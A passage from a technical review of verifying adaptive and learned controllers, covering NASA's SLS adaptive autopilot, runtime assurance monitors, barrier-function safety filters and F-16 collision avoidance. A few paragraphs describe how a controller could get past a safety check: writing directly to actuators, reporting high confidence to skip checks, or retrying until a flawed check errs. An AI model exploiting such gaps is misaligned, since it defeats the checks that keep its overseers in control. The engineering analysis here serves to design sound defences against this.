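Widening one of the filters to track the nose angle more precisely reduced the delay the aircraft could tolerate from 146 to 116 milliseconds, as the theory predicts. Later tests used a full-size Learjet whose behaviour engineers could alter in flight. Cotting, Jeffrey and colleagues (2016) reported in *Can I get L1 on?* that it handled consistently and safely in every altered configuration, although the control law was given no details of the changes.

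These results do not settle the dispute, because the table compares L1 only against having no feedback at all, and a good fixed controller might have earned the same ratings. Ortega and Panteley say the successes do not surprise them, since controllers with a running total are known to be robust. The design of the scale-model controller supports their view. Hovakimyan and colleagues describe an update that multiplies the prediction error by a fixed matrix 600 times a second, followed by fixed filters. Apart from a schedule for extreme flight conditions, nothing in the design changes how the controller reacts to a fresh error, so it is hardly adaptive by the test used earlier for the cruise control's running total.

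This mostly makes safety easier to judge, because reviewers can check a nearly fixed linear controller with standard methods. But they should ask for a comparison with the equivalent fixed controller, and they should not take the supporters' term "fast adaptation" to mean that the software can learn new gains.

Adaptation also cannot be arbitrarily fast on a real computer. *Passive Fault Tolerance through Tension-to-Thrust Feed-Forward* (2026) describes an L1 layer for drones that carry a load on cables, which updates every 0.2 milliseconds. Its adaptation gain must be high enough for adaptation to keep up with the filter, but above 400 times that minimum, the sampled update itself becomes unstable.

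### Why the proofs do not carry over to large networks

The cancellation in the stability proof worked because the error was a known signal multiplied by a parameter error. In a network with several layers, the effect of one weight depends on the others. Suppose two weights in series give the output w₁w₂x and both should equal 1. If each is too high by 0.1, the output is wrong by 0.21x, of which 0.20x comes from the two errors separately and 0.01x from their product. If each is too high by 2, each part is 4x. The adaptation law cannot cancel the product term, so the proof holds only near the right weights.

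Patil (2026), in *Neural ODEs Meet Concurrent Learning*, applies the older tools, leakage and projection, to a deep network. He splits the network's training signal into the form that the proof needs plus a remainder, part of which grows with the square of the weight error. Projection, together with leakage strong enough to outweigh that part, keeps the weight errors bounded. However, the analysis assumes that some other input already keeps the machine's motion bounded, so its guarantee covers learning a model but not controlling an unstable machine. Patil also notes that, unless the signals are varied enough, no adaptation law can locate the weights more precisely than the projection region does.

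Keeping every weight within a set range may still permit almost any behaviour. If a command is the sum of a million weighted signals of size 1, moving every weight by 0.001 can change the command by 1,000. With only ten weights, the most it can change is 0.01. Designers can infer much more from a range limit when few weights can move, so they often freeze most of the network.

The simplest version adapts only the last layer. *Model-Reference Adaptive Flight Control of a 95-mg Insect-Scale Flapping-Wing Aerial Robot* (2026) describes a flying robot that estimates a disturbing force as a weighted sum of fixed bell-shaped functions of its state, and adapts only the weights. The force is therefore a known signal multiplied by the adaptive parameters, so the Lyapunov argument applies again. The paper's stability analysis still neglects another lag, that of the separate controller for the robot's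 tilt. Engineers have to check on the robot that this controller is fast enough for the lag to be ignored.

*Adapting Neural Robot Dynamics on the Fly for Predictive Control* uses an intermediate approach for the drone with extra mass mentioned earlier. The researchers froze all of the network's weights, about 10,000 in total, and inserted a small adjustable matrix into each layer. Each matrix acts only along the directions in which that layer's weights have the largest effect. With four such directions per layer, for example, the software would adjust 64 numbers. Setting them all to zero restores the original network, so leakage would pull the controller back towards a model that engineers have tested, which is much better than pulling a gain towards zero. But the adjustable numbers are still inside several layers, so the simple proof does not apply.

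Other designs adapt through a small internal memory. In *RAPTOR* (2025), a single recurrent network (one that carries memory from step to step) controls a wide range of four-rotor drones without retraining. Many recurrent networks are built to keep each memory value between −1 and 1, but this limit does not prove that the drone is stable for every value the memory can take.

A designer can also restrict the network's outputs. In *Temporal Attention for Adaptive Control of Euler-Lagrange Systems with Unobservable Memory* (2026), the learned component chooses the gains of a conventional controller instead of commanding the motors, and it adapts to one hidden quantity within one physical task. According to the paper, this narrow scope allows stability guarantees that general methods for learning to adapt cannot offer. The learned component also acts only through a few numbers with a physical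 meaning, which the software can cap just as it capped the carriage's gain.

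## A verified case from design to flight: the adaptive autopilot of NASA's Moon rocket

NASA's Moon rocket, the Space Launch System (SLS), flies with an adaptive controller of this restricted kind. A four-engine core stage and two solid-fuel boosters lift the rocket, which steers by tilting their nozzles. Most of its autopilot is a gain schedule derived from that of the Saturn rockets. A component called *Adaptive Augmenting Control* multiplies the scheduled command in each axis (roll, pitch and yaw) by a single adaptive number.

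### Why NASA added it

In *Path to First Flight of Adaptive Augmenting Control*, VanZwieten, Wall and colleagues (2023) justify the adaptive controller partly with a review of launch failures from 1990 to 2002. They write that advanced guidance and control might have mitigated 41% of the failures that began in other subsystems.

*A Plan for Advanced Guidance and Control Technology* (Hanson, 2002) is the source of the 41% figure, which is much weaker evidence for adaptive control than it seems. Hanson looked at failures of expendable rockets and judged whether better guidance and control would have saved a reusable vehicle with the same fault. For 14 of the 16 failures he lists, the remedy is to abort and choose a new path to a landing, usually because an engine had stopped early, and the SLS multiplier cannot do that. Only two of the 16 call for a controller that adapts. The first Pegasus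 XL lost control in 1994 because its aerodynamic data were poor, and the first Delta III ran out of hydraulic fluid in 1998 while counteracting an unexpected rolling motion. If 16 failures make up 41% of the total, these two make up about 5%.

VanZwieten and colleagues add a third example, the Conestoga rocket of 1995. Its designers had the wrong frequency for one of the ways the rocket could bend. The controller and the bending kept driving each other in a sustained oscillation, called a limit cycle, until the nozzle actuators ran out of fluid.

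The SLS rocket is hard to control because it is long and flexible, its propellant sloshes, and the air tends to turn it away from its heading. According to Wall, Orr and VanZwieten (2014), in *Space Launch System Implementation of Adaptive Augmenting Control*, the fixed control design met every stability criterion, but with little margin. The team therefore wanted adaptation to make the rocket more robust if a flight went outside the expected conditions, and to "do no harm" if it stayed within them. They also kept the option to switch the adaptation off.

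### The adaptation law, term by term

A rocket like this becomes unstable if its gain is too low, because the nozzles respond too weakly to stop the air from turning it over. It also becomes unstable if the gain is too high, because the controller then excites bending or slosh, or its actuators lag too far behind its commands. The adaptation law therefore needs one signal that raises the gain and another that lowers it.

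The original version, from Orr and VanZwieten, in *Robust, Practical Adaptive Control for Launch Vehicles* (2012), is

$$\dot{k}_a = \frac{k_{\max}-k_a}{k_{\max}}\,a\,e^2 \;-\; \alpha\,k_a\,y \;-\; \beta\,(k_T-1), \qquad k_T = 0.5 + k_a$$

The total multiplier is k_T, and k_a is the part of it that adapts.

The error term, with a = 500, raises the gain. The software compares the rocket's motion with that of a simple reference model. The signal e is half the difference in angle plus the difference in rotation rate, so an error that is already shrinking counts for less. Squaring e means small errors have little effect, as in the carriage's law. The fraction in front falls to zero as k_a approaches its maximum, k_max = 1.5.

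The high-frequency term, with α = 50,000, lowers the gain. The software filters the nozzle command to keep only oscillations faster than about 0.3 cycles per second, then squares and smooths the result to get y. Bending and actuator trouble cause oscillations in this band, while ordinary steering is mostly slower. Orr and VanZwieten call this part the *spectral damper*.

The return term is a form of leakage that pulls the multiplier towards 1 instead of zero, which returns the autopilot to the schedule that engineers have verified. With β = 0.05, a departure from 1 shrinks by 63% in 20 seconds once its cause is gone.

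Setting the multiplier's rate of change to zero gives the value it would eventually reach under each steady signal, using the published settings and angles in radians.

| Steady signal | Multiplier settles at |
|---|---|
| No error and no fast oscillation | 1.00 |
| Rocket 0.5° from the reference model | 1.11 |
| Rocket 1° from the reference model | 1.34 |
| Rocket 4° from the reference model | 1.89 |
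| Nozzle command oscillating by ±0.05° | 0.86 |
| Nozzle command oscillating by ±0.25° | 0.55 |

The equation also keeps the multiplier between 0.5 and 2.0 whatever the rocket does, as long as the multiplier starts in that range. At 2.0 the error term is zero, and the other two terms can only lower the multiplier. At 0.5 the high-frequency term is zero, and the other two can only raise it.

The high-frequency term derives from the X-15's MH-96 autopilot. But the SLS multiplier normally stays at 1, whereas the MH-96 kept its gain near the stability limit. The SLS's digital filter also does not saturate the way the MH-96's electronics did.

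Orr and VanZwieten simulated ten flights with the same settings each time. In four of them, the fixed controller alone lost control or drove the structure towards failure, and adding the multiplier prevented this. In one flight, they tripled the aerodynamic moment that turns the rocket and added a severe change of wind, and the multiplier rose to nearly 1.5. In another, they lowered the main bending frequency by 30% and doubled its strength at the sensor. The multiplier fell almost to 0.5 as soon as the software enabled it, ten seconds after lift-off, and later returned towards 1.

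The law that flew in 2022 has a simpler form:

$$k_T = H(s)\,\Big[\,1 + K_e\,y_e - K_s\,y_s\,\Big]_{k_{\min}}^{k_{\max}}$$

Here y_e measures the error, y_s measures the fast oscillation, and K_e and K_s are constants. The brackets clip the sum to fixed limits, and k_max now limits the total multiplier. The filter H smooths the result. VanZwieten and colleagues chose a filter that strongly suppresses fast changes, because the gain could go into a limit cycle when large inputs pushed it to its limits. They also filtered constant errors out of y_e, so a steady disturbance like the carriage's belt cannot hold the gain at its upper limit.

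### How the limits relate to stability margins

A controller's *gain margin* is the factor by which its gain can change before the loop becomes unstable. Engineers express it in decibels, as 20 times the base-10 logarithm of the factor, so doubling the gain is a change of 6 dB and halving it is −6 dB. SLS designers normally require 6 dB in both directions. A rocket that just meets this requirement is stable at any constant gain multiplier between 0.5 and 2.0, which were the multiplier's limits in the early design.

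This is why the team multiplied the command instead of adding a correction to it. A multiplier of 1.3 uses 2.3 dB of the upper margin, and a reviewer can look up its effect on the rocket in the standard stability charts. An added correction can't be converted to decibels of margin this simply.

However, the limits let the adaptation use up the whole required margin. If a rocket matches its model exactly and has 6 dB of margin, but the multiplier still reaches 2.0, the rocket is on the edge of instability. The designers argue that the multiplier should rise that far only when the rocket responds too weakly, in which case the extra gain restores margin. This is reasonable, but it depends on the error signal being correct. For early flights, Orr and VanZwieten suggest setting the limits inside the margins, which makes the safety case easier but reduces the autopilot's ability to rescue a failing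 rocket.

### Why thousands of simulated flights tested very little

Rocket engineers usually check an autopilot with *Monte Carlo* simulation, in which a computer runs the mission many times under randomly varied conditions. A typical SLS set varies about 450 quantities, including winds, thrust, slosh and sensor errors. VanZwieten, Hannan and Wall (2017), in *Evaluating the Stability of NASA's Space Launch System with Adaptive Augmenting Control*, explain why this was a poor test of the adaptation. The fixed controller was designed to cope with all the expected variations, so the runs hardly exercised the multiplier, though they were good evidence that it did no harm in ordinary flights.

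More runs would not have helped much. Suppose the multiplier moves far from 1 only when some quantity is at least four standard deviations from its expected value. If that quantity follows a normal distribution, this happens about once in 16,000 flights, so 2,000 simulated flights have only a 12% chance of including even one such case. If engineers double the quantity's spread, it will deviate by at least that original amount in about 91 of the 2,000 flights.

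When the NASA team doubled most of the variations, the adaptation still had only a minor effect on performance. The main exception was yaw during booster burnout, when adaptation reduced the errors caused by one booster losing thrust before the other. But the team did not widen the variations in bending or in the nozzle actuators, which are among the most likely causes of a large drop in gain.

So the team also wrote *stressing cases*, single simulated flights in which they deliberately broke something. They had 48 by the time of their assessment. In one case that Wall and colleagues describe, the air destabilises the rocket more than expected, the winds are severe, and both actuators on one engine jam at full travel when aerodynamic pressure is highest. The load exceeds the structural limit with the fixed controller but stays well below it with adaptation, and the multiplier returns to 1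 afterwards.

In several other cases, the multiplier only reduces a growing oscillation to a small, steady one. In one case where the controller excites the rocket's bending, the nozzle actuators reach their failure limit without adaptation, but with it they exceed only their design specification, near the end of the core stage's flight. The team also looked for cases in which the adaptation could not save the rocket.

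### What each analysis could establish

From 2014 to 2016, the NASA Engineering and Safety Center and the SLS programme assessed the algorithm with several methods, because no single method covered all of it.

| Method | What it covered | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard margins at constant multipliers | The effect of leaving the gain at any value from 0.5 to 2.0 | A changing multiplier |
| Circle criterion | Any changing multiplier within a calculated range | A rocket that differs from its model |
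| Lyapunov analysis | The error and return terms, in a modified form | The high-frequency term and the hard limits |
| Describing functions | The high-frequency term and limit cycles | Gives only approximate results |
| Margins measured in full simulation | How much extra gain or delay the whole system tolerates | Only the simulated flights |
| Stressing cases | Large faults that force the gain to move | Faults that nobody thought of |

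The *circle criterion* is a test on a loop's frequency response. A loop that passes stays stable however its gain varies between two bounds, which rules out the instability that can come from switching between gains that are each safe on their own. VanZwieten and colleagues list as a limitation that the test assumes a gain with no memory, while theirs depends on past motion. This seems a small problem, because the proof covers every variation within the bounds, whatever produces it. A larger limitation is that they applied the test to a rocket that behaved as modelled. They used the result to judge whether the gain limits were reasonable, and recommended tightening them if a later analysis found that the gain had less room to vary.

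The Lyapunov analysis revealed a fault in the algorithm, which multiplied one signal by the adaptive gain but used a different one to adjust the gain. Lyapunov proofs rely on a cancellation that requires the same signal in both places. The assessment team proved stability for a version that corrected this fault and squared the error. With the return term included, the proof shows only that the errors end up within some bound, not that they vanish. NASA then incorporated the recommended changes into the flight design.

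VanZwieten and colleagues write in their 2023 account that no known stability technique applied to the high-frequency term, so the team used describing functions, the method that also predicted the X-15's limit cycle. From these they derived a curve of how strongly the term reacts at each frequency, and used it to set the filters. The analysis also helped them remove some unwanted behaviour that had appeared in simulation.

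To measure the benefit, the team ran a detailed simulation with and without adaptation, changing the fixed gain until the rocket became unstable. Adaptation added about 5 dB of gain margin on average, so the system tolerated a gain error about 1.8 times as large. It added as little as 2.8 dB while the rocket was making small programmed test movements, because the software made the adaptation less sensitive then. Adaptation corrects a wrong gain with a multiplier, which cannot remove a delay. It slightly reduced the tolerance for delay, by about 5° of lag against a guideline of 30°.

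Most of this published evidence comes from people who built the algorithm. VanZwieten, for example, co-wrote both the 2012 design paper and the 2017 assessment. The assessment openly describes what each method leaves out, and it led to changes, but it is not a review by outsiders.

### A fighter that flew like a rocket

By 2013 the adaptive part was the only piece of the SLS autopilot that had never flown. NASA installed the prototype software on an F/A-18 fighter. Hanson, Miller and colleagues describe in *Launch Vehicle Manual Steering with Adaptive Augmenting Control* how the fighter imitated the rocket, which is much larger and responds more slowly. An onboard computer simulated the rocket, including its bending and the sloshing of its fuel, and a second controller suppressed the fighter's own response and made the aircraft follow the simulation.

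In each run, the aircraft started with its nose about 35° up and pitched down at 0.75° per second, close to the rocket's average rate before it drops its boosters. Each run lasted about 70 seconds. The team flew 95 runs, some normal and others with simulated faults such as jammed nozzles. Only the pitch axis was active, and the software would disengage if the simulated rocket exceeded its structural limits.

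These flights tested the code with real sensors, turbulence and computing delays, but most of the faults existed only in the onboard simulation. In a more demanding test, the team deliberately made a vibration of the fighter's own airframe unstable in the control loop, and the adaptive system suppressed it.

Two pilots also steered 25 trajectories by hand, because engineers worried that a pilot and an adaptive controller might both respond to the same error by correcting harder. The pilots adapted too, which made it harder to compare flights with the controller's adaptation on and off. One pilot rated the aircraft as prone to growing oscillations on his first attempt at a normal trajectory with adaptation off, then steered more gently on his second and gave the same configuration a milder rating. A team testing an adaptive machine with a human operator should therefore repeat the baseline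 at the beginning and end of the session, as this team did.

### Artemis I

SLS first flew on 16 November 2022, on the uncrewed Artemis I mission. The adaptation was active until the main engines shut down, about eight minutes after launch, whereas in 2014 the designers had enabled it only until the boosters separated. Sloss (2023), in *NASA flight software for SLS navigates through clean first launch*, reports that early reviews of the data found no hardware or software faults during the ascent.

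The multipliers mostly stayed within 10% of 1, a change of less than 1 dB. The yaw multiplier moved further from 1 between 110 and 130 seconds, as the boosters burned out unevenly. The designers had expected a response then, and it stayed well within the range of their simulations.

After the boosters separated, the roll multiplier and the errors in roll angle and rate varied more than predicted. VanZwieten and colleagues attribute this to friction in the bearings on which the core-stage engines swivel. When they included this friction in the simulation, the simulated roll activity also increased.

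Engineers had some warning of the friction. Wall, Russell and colleagues (2023) explain in *Flight Performance and Stability of Space Launch System Core Stage* that engineers had long left it out of their simplified models because Space Shuttle flights with the same engines and bearings had shown no sign of it. It was also negligible when they moved the SLS engines without firing them, and became noticeable only when they fired the engines on a test stand, with the full thrust pressing on the bearings. When a command is very small, friction can hold the nozzle still while the surrounding structure flexes, so the steering is weaker and later than the model predicts.

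Worst-case models showed that a small, slow limit cycle was possible in flight, and NASA studied and accepted this before launch. The flight data contained small oscillations that friction may have influenced, but no clear limit cycle. These were unmodelled dynamics in a part that engineers had used for decades, and a test without thrust would have missed them.

Artemis I is good evidence that the adaptation does no harm in a normal flight. Because nothing went wrong, the launch provides little evidence about whether the adaptation can save a failing flight. That evidence still comes from the stressing cases, the analyses and the fighter tests.

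### Artemis II

Four astronauts launched on the second SLS on 1 April 2026. Military Aerospace's *Artemis II launch marks new era in lunar exploration* (2026) reports that the core stage steered with its nozzles and shut down as planned after about eight and a half minutes, but does not mention the adaptive function. NASA does not appear to have published whether the function was on or how its multipliers behaved.

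The adaptive function was probably on during Artemis II. It has been part of the standard autopilot since 2012, the first flight gave no obvious reason to remove it, and NASA describes the rocket's major sections as unchanged. This is an inference, though, because the software can fly the rocket without it. Askins (2026), of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, promised in a May conference record to present data from the launch as they became available. Until NASA publishes the multipliers, a safety case for another machine should not cite Artemis II as a crewed flight of adaptive control.

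### What other machines can borrow

The algorithm, which adjusts one multiplier in each of three axes, had its first launch about eleven years after it was first presented inside NASA. VanZwieten and colleagues count roughly two years of initial design, one of flight tests, two of intensive verification and six of further checks as the rocket's models changed. Much of the last period followed the rocket's schedule, so a similar project on a finished machine might need closer to five years.

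Several of these methods would work on other machines. Engineers could add a multiplier that rests at 1 to a robot arm's well-tested fixed controller, and derive the multiplier's limits from measured margins. While there is still time to change the design, they could write stress tests that force the multiplier to both ends of its range. They could also log the multiplier, since an unexpected change in its value can reveal physics missing from the model, as it did for the rocket's roll.

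The approach requires a fixed controller that already works and a plant for which gain margins are meaningful. It would not help a walking robot that needs a different gait after losing a leg, because changing the overall gain cannot produce a new gait. It also would not help a rocket that simultaneously needs more gain to resist aerodynamic forces and less gain to avoid bending, if no single value satisfies both.

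Verification also gets much harder with more parameters. Engineers can examine all eight combinations of extreme values for three multipliers. The 64 adjustable numbers in the earlier drone example have about 18 billion billion such combinations, and engineers have no standard margin for how far each number may safely move. But crashing a drone costs far less than crashing a Moon rocket, so drone engineers can add weight, delay and damage to the real machine until the adaptation reaches its limits, and repeat the test hundreds of times.

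## Putting a verified check between the software and the actuators

Engineers could examine the Moon rocket's adaptive autopilot thoroughly because only three of its numbers adapt. When thousands of numbers adapt, engineers can leave the controller unverified and verify a smaller component that decides which of its commands reach the actuators. This approach, called *runtime assurance*, is the kind of "safety net" that Rohrs and colleagues wanted behind adaptive controllers in 1985.

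### A machine approaching a wall

Suppose a self-adjusting controller drives a machine towards a wall at 2 m/s. Full braking slows the machine at 4 m/s², and the brakes take 0.1 seconds to respond. The machine therefore needs this much room to stop:

$$d_{\text{stop}} = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 2 \times 0.1 + \frac{2^2}{2 \times 4} = 0.7\ \text{m}$$

The check must act at 0.7 m, because at 0.6 m the machine has not touched anything but can no longer avoid the collision. Schoellig and colleagues note more generally that a machine can satisfy every constraint at one moment and still be unable to avoid breaking one later. At every control step, the check therefore has to keep the machine in a state from which it can still stop.

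1. The controller proposes a command, such as an acceleration of 1 m/s².
2. A verified monitor predicts the machine's position and speed after one step of that command.
3. The monitor calculates whether the *fallback controller*, which here just applies full braking, could still stop the machine from there.
4. If it could, the command goes to the motor. If not, the fallback controller takes over. It can still stop the machine, because the monitor confirmed this one step earlier.

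The monitor has to predict the distance at the next check because the machine travels 10 cm between checks, even at 20 checks a second. A monitor that only compared the current distance with 0.7 m might measure 0.75 m at one check and 0.65 m at the next, when it is too late.

The calculation is only as accurate as its braking figure. If worn pads reduce the braking to 3 m/s², the machine needs 0.87 m to stop. A check that acts 0.7 m from the wall then lets the machine hit it at 1 m/s, even though the monitor's code has no errors. An engineer can guard against this by using the weakest braking the machine could plausibly have.

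The monitor needs no information about the controller's parameters. If a drifting gain made the machine swing towards the wall, the monitor would respond to the swing, whatever its cause. A monitor that checked only the parameters would have missed one of the instabilities that Rohrs and colleagues found, because the parameters were still in their safe range when it happened.

### Simplex, barrier functions and shields

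The *Simplex architecture* switches between an advanced controller and a simple verified one. Seto, Krogh and colleagues described it in 1998 as a way to upgrade control software safely while the system runs. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, explain that it separates capability from authority. The advanced controller may be much more capable, but its commands take effect only while the monitor's conditions hold. The fallback controller doesn't have to do the same job. It can brake the machine to a stop, which halts the work but which engineers can prove is safe.

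A *safety filter* changes a command as little as it can instead of replacing the whole controller. Many filters use a *control barrier function*, a number b(x) that is zero or positive in every state of the safe set and negative outside it. The filter passes a command only if

$$b(x_{k+1}) - b(x_k) \ge -\alpha\big(b(x_k)\big)$$

Here x_k is the current state and x_{k+1} is the state the model predicts after the command. The function α(b) is zero when b is zero, increases with b and never exceeds b. With the simple choice α(b) = γb, where γ is between 0 and 1, the rule becomes b(x_{k+1}) ≥ (1 − γ) b(x_k). The safety margin may then shrink by at most a fraction γ at each step, so it can approach zero but never become negative. When a proposed command breaks the rule, the filter calculates the nearest command that satisfies it.

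If we ignore reaction time, a suitable function for the machine approaching the wall is b = d − v²/8, the gap that would be left after full braking. Full braking keeps b constant, so the machine always has at least one permitted command. At 2 m/s and 20 steps a second, b falls by 0.1 m per step if the machine does not slow down. With γ = 0.1, the filter first intervenes about 1.5 m from the wall, and at 1.4 m it brakes at 0.4 m/s², a tenth of the maximum. With γ = 1, it does not intervene until 0.6 m, then brakes at full force almost at once.

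Finding b is difficult. If b is the distance d and γ = 0.1, a machine still moving at 2 m/s when it is 0.9 m away would have to brake at 8 m/s², twice what its brakes can deliver. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability finds the largest possible safe set by calculating over a grid of states, but the grid quickly becomes too big as variables are added. With 100 values per variable, two variables need 10,000 points and eight need 10¹⁶. *Predictive safety filters* avoid this by planning a backup path at every step to a small set of states that engineers have already proved safe. They need less calculation beforehand but more while the machine runs.

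In reinforcement learning, where software learns by trial and error, researchers call a check that overrides unsafe actions a *shield*. Shields are especially useful during training, because the software has to try unfamiliar actions to find out what they do. For the machine at the wall, an engineer could divide distance and speed into cells and work backwards from the wall to mark every cell from which a collision is unavoidable. The shield would then block any action that leads to a marked cell. *Model predictive shielding* instead simulates a fixed backup policy from the next state, as the monitor did with full braking, so the engineer doesn't have to mark cells in advance.

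### Why the controller may change freely

The main attraction of runtime assurance is that the safety argument rests on the check, so the controller can adapt, retrain or be replaced without a new argument. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) proves conditions under which this holds for every possible controller, even a malicious one that has access to the machine's true state and changes in the middle of a run.

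The first condition is that the controller can reach the actuators only through the check. The check cannot limit commands that the controller writes directly to a motor. Engineers should also look for less obvious paths, such as a service port or a shared data bus.

The check can certify a whole set of actions as safe, in which case the machine executes a proposal only if it belongs to that set. The controller must not be able to weaken the certification. Wan and colleagues give the example of a rule that skips the check when the controller reports high confidence. A controller that always reported high confidence would never be checked, and an adaptive controller could drift into that behaviour without anyone intending it.

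The third condition is a proof, completed before the machine runs, that the fallback keeps the machine safe as long as every certified set so far has been correct. Under these conditions, the probability of a safety violation during a run is at most

$$\Gamma + \sum_t \varepsilon_t + \eta$$

Γ is the chance that the true state is ever outside the range that the check estimates from the sensors. ε_t is the chance that the check certifies an unsafe set at step t even though its estimate is right, and η is the risk left over in the fallback proof. Because ε_t is summed over every step, a value of one in a million adds up to 18% in an hour at 50 decisions a second (180,000 steps). Wan and colleagues therefore recommend a check that calculates its set by a fixed, exact procedure, which makes every ε_t zero.

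The formula contains nothing about the controller, so a new controller needs no new argument. A bad controller causes more rejections and gets less work done, but the bound stays the same. The bound does depend on the machine, so new brakes might need a new argument.

### Ten tries at a 5% error

Many existing checks test each proposed action separately. Suppose each test wrongly admits an unsafe action 5% of the time, and the controller has ten proposals, all unsafe. It submits them one after another and executes the first that passes. If the errors are independent, the chance that an unsafe action gets through is

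$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$$

With 50 proposals, it is 92%. Planners often generate many candidates or try again after a rejection, and a long enough search will find the check's mistakes even if the controller is not trying to defeat the check.

The chance that at least one of the ten tests errs ranges from 5%, if they always err together, to 50%, if no two ever do. A designer who doesn't know how the errors are related has to assume 50%.

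A certified set avoids the problem. At the wall, the check could calculate from the estimated distance and speed that any acceleration up to 0.5 m/s² is safe for the next step. There may be a 5% chance that the estimate is too wrong to support this limit. But the check applies the same limit to all 50 proposals, so the chance of executing an unsafe one is still at most 5%, though that is far too high for a real machine. Wan and colleagues proved that certifying a set in this way is necessary and sufficient for a bound on unsafe proposals that holds for every controller. They do not claim that it is necessary for avoiding accidents, since an action that the check cannot certify may still be harmless.

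To build the set, the check considers every state the sensors have not ruled out and keeps only the actions that are safe in all of them. If 13 quantities are each estimated with 95% confidence and the errors are independent, the chance that all 13 estimates are right is only 51%, though it is easy to mistakenly treat the combination as 95% certain.

### What poor sensing rules out

Dust makes it hard for the machine's sensor to tell whether the wall is 0.6 m or 1.5 m away. Continuing at 2 m/s for another step is safe at the longer distance and not at the shorter one. Wan and colleagues proved a limit that applies to any check in this position:

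$$\bar{\alpha} + \beta + \delta \ge 1$$

ᾱ is the chance that the check certifies an unsafe action when the wall is near, and β is the chance that it refuses to let the machine continue when the wall is far. δ measures how different the sensor data are in the two cases, from 0 if they look identical to 1 if nobody could confuse them. If δ is 0.2 and the designer insists on an ᾱ of at most 1%, then β is at least 79%. When the wall is far away, the check will stop the machine needlessly at least 79 times in 100, and no cleverer algorithm can improve on that with the same data.

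The designer can still make the machine safe without a way to tell the two cases apart. The machine could travel slowly enough to stop in either case, or the fallback could take over whenever dust appears. Keeping the machine at least 0.6 m from every wall at that speed would also work.

Two checks based on the same information can produce very different results. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) compares two ways to keep small drones apart when satellite navigation is poor, both starting from the same worst-case estimate of the drones' positions. In one, a barrier function restricted the learned policy's actions one step at a time, which gave no measurable safety improvement. In the other, the policy received the worst-case positions as its observations, and near midair collisions fell by 90%. The paper's explanation is that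 the one-step restriction interrupted avoidance manoeuvres that the policy had learned to carry out over several steps.

This result is a serious objection to simple action filters, but the better method lacks the separation that Wan and colleagues proved. It works because the policy has learned to avoid other drones, and a policy that keeps adapting could lose that skill. For a self-adjusting controller, it makes sense to correct the observations and still check the actions. A check that plans several steps ahead might also interfere less with the manoeuvres.

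### Evidence from fighter jets

The check with the longest field record is the F-16's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System* (Auto GCAS), which overrides human pilots. Pilots are also unverified controllers, and they can lose consciousness in hard turns. Auto GCAS monitors the terrain and the aircraft's path. When it predicts a crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls up, then returns control to the pilot. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes a trainee who passed out in a hard turn and survived because the system took over.

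Flying a controllable aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024). The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports that the collision avoidance system has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014 and can prevent 98% of these deaths. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* counts 12 saves and 13 pilots. Neither page is dated, so the counts may come from different years. Both organisations helped to develop the system. The F-35 has had it since 2019, and the trade magazine Aviation Week reports that the US Navy will fit it to the Super Hornet and the Growler.

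These rescues show that a check can work for years without anyone verifying the controller. But a count of rescues leaves out the times the system intervened needlessly or failed to intervene. Auto GCAS also has an easier task than many checks would, because it guards against one hazard with one standard manoeuvre.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a more flexible check on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. Their model of the jet has eight variables, too many for a grid. Instead, the software repeatedly simulates a backup manoeuvre, a 180° turn at constant altitude, and records the smallest safety margin h along the way. This is the same idea as simulating full braking and measuring the gap that remains. It then mixes the pilot's command with the backup command:

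$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{backup}}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta h}$$

β is a tuning constant here. Far from any limit, λ is almost zero and the pilot has full control. At the limit, λ is 1 and the backup has full control.

In September 2024, the team flew 14 test points over five flights, with a pilot who deliberately tried to break the limits.

| Limit | Setting | Result |
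|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 18,700 to 22,700 feet | Held, with some bouncing near the limit |
| Boundary on the map | A line the jet must not cross | Held, even when the pilot banked hard towards it |
| Force on the pilot | 0.2 to 4 g | Exceeded by fractions of a g |

Singletary and colleagues report a 100% success rate, which overstates the result given the last row. They explain that the jet's real response to a command is more complicated than the simple lag in their model. This is the same kind of error as assuming that brakes give 4 m/s² when they give 3. The error was small here, and a slightly tighter limit on the commands would have allowed for it.

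The VISTA can fly under AI control, but a human flew all of these tests. In an earlier test, also under human command, a similar filter brought a four-rotor drone to a stop from over 100 km/h before it crossed a virtual wall. Earlier research on barrier functions for fixed-wing aircraft, including versions that use learning, had not gone beyond theory and simulation. Singletary also runs a company that develops this technology commercially.

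A pilot who tries to exceed the limits tests the check much better than one who cooperates. If the check meets the conditions that Wan and colleagues set out, replacing the pilot with a neural network should not weaken it. But the proof assumes that the model is right. A network could issue rapid combinations of commands that no pilot would try, and these might expose errors in the model that the flights did not. A team that wants to use such a check with a learned controller should therefore flight-test the check with a learned controller, or at least with software that searches for commands that defeat it.

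### The aviation standard

The standards body ASTM publishes a standard for this arrangement in aircraft, ASTM F3269. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), is mainly for drones, but ASTM notes that parts of it may suit crewed aircraft. It replaced *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2017), which covered only drones.

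The standard calls any component that has not gone through accepted aviation design checks a *complex function*. A self-adjusting controller would normally be one. Four verified components surround it:

- An input manager checks the sensor data, for example by rejecting a compass heading of 400° or comparing independent measurements.
- A safety monitor decides whether the complex function may stay in control.
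- One or more recovery functions provide the fallback.
- A switch connects exactly one source of commands to the aircraft at any time.

The designer sets two boundaries. Crossing the *trigger threshold* activates a recovery function, and crossing the *predefined bounds* means the whole arrangement has failed. For the machine at the wall, the bound is the wall and the threshold at 2 m/s is the 0.7 m line. The designer must account for every delay between the sensor reading and the end of the recovery, including the 0.1 seconds in this example.

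The standard also defines where the protection applies:

$$D_{\text{RTA}} = \Big(\bigcup_i D_{RF_i}\Big) \cap \Big(\bigcup_j D_{M_j}\Big)$$

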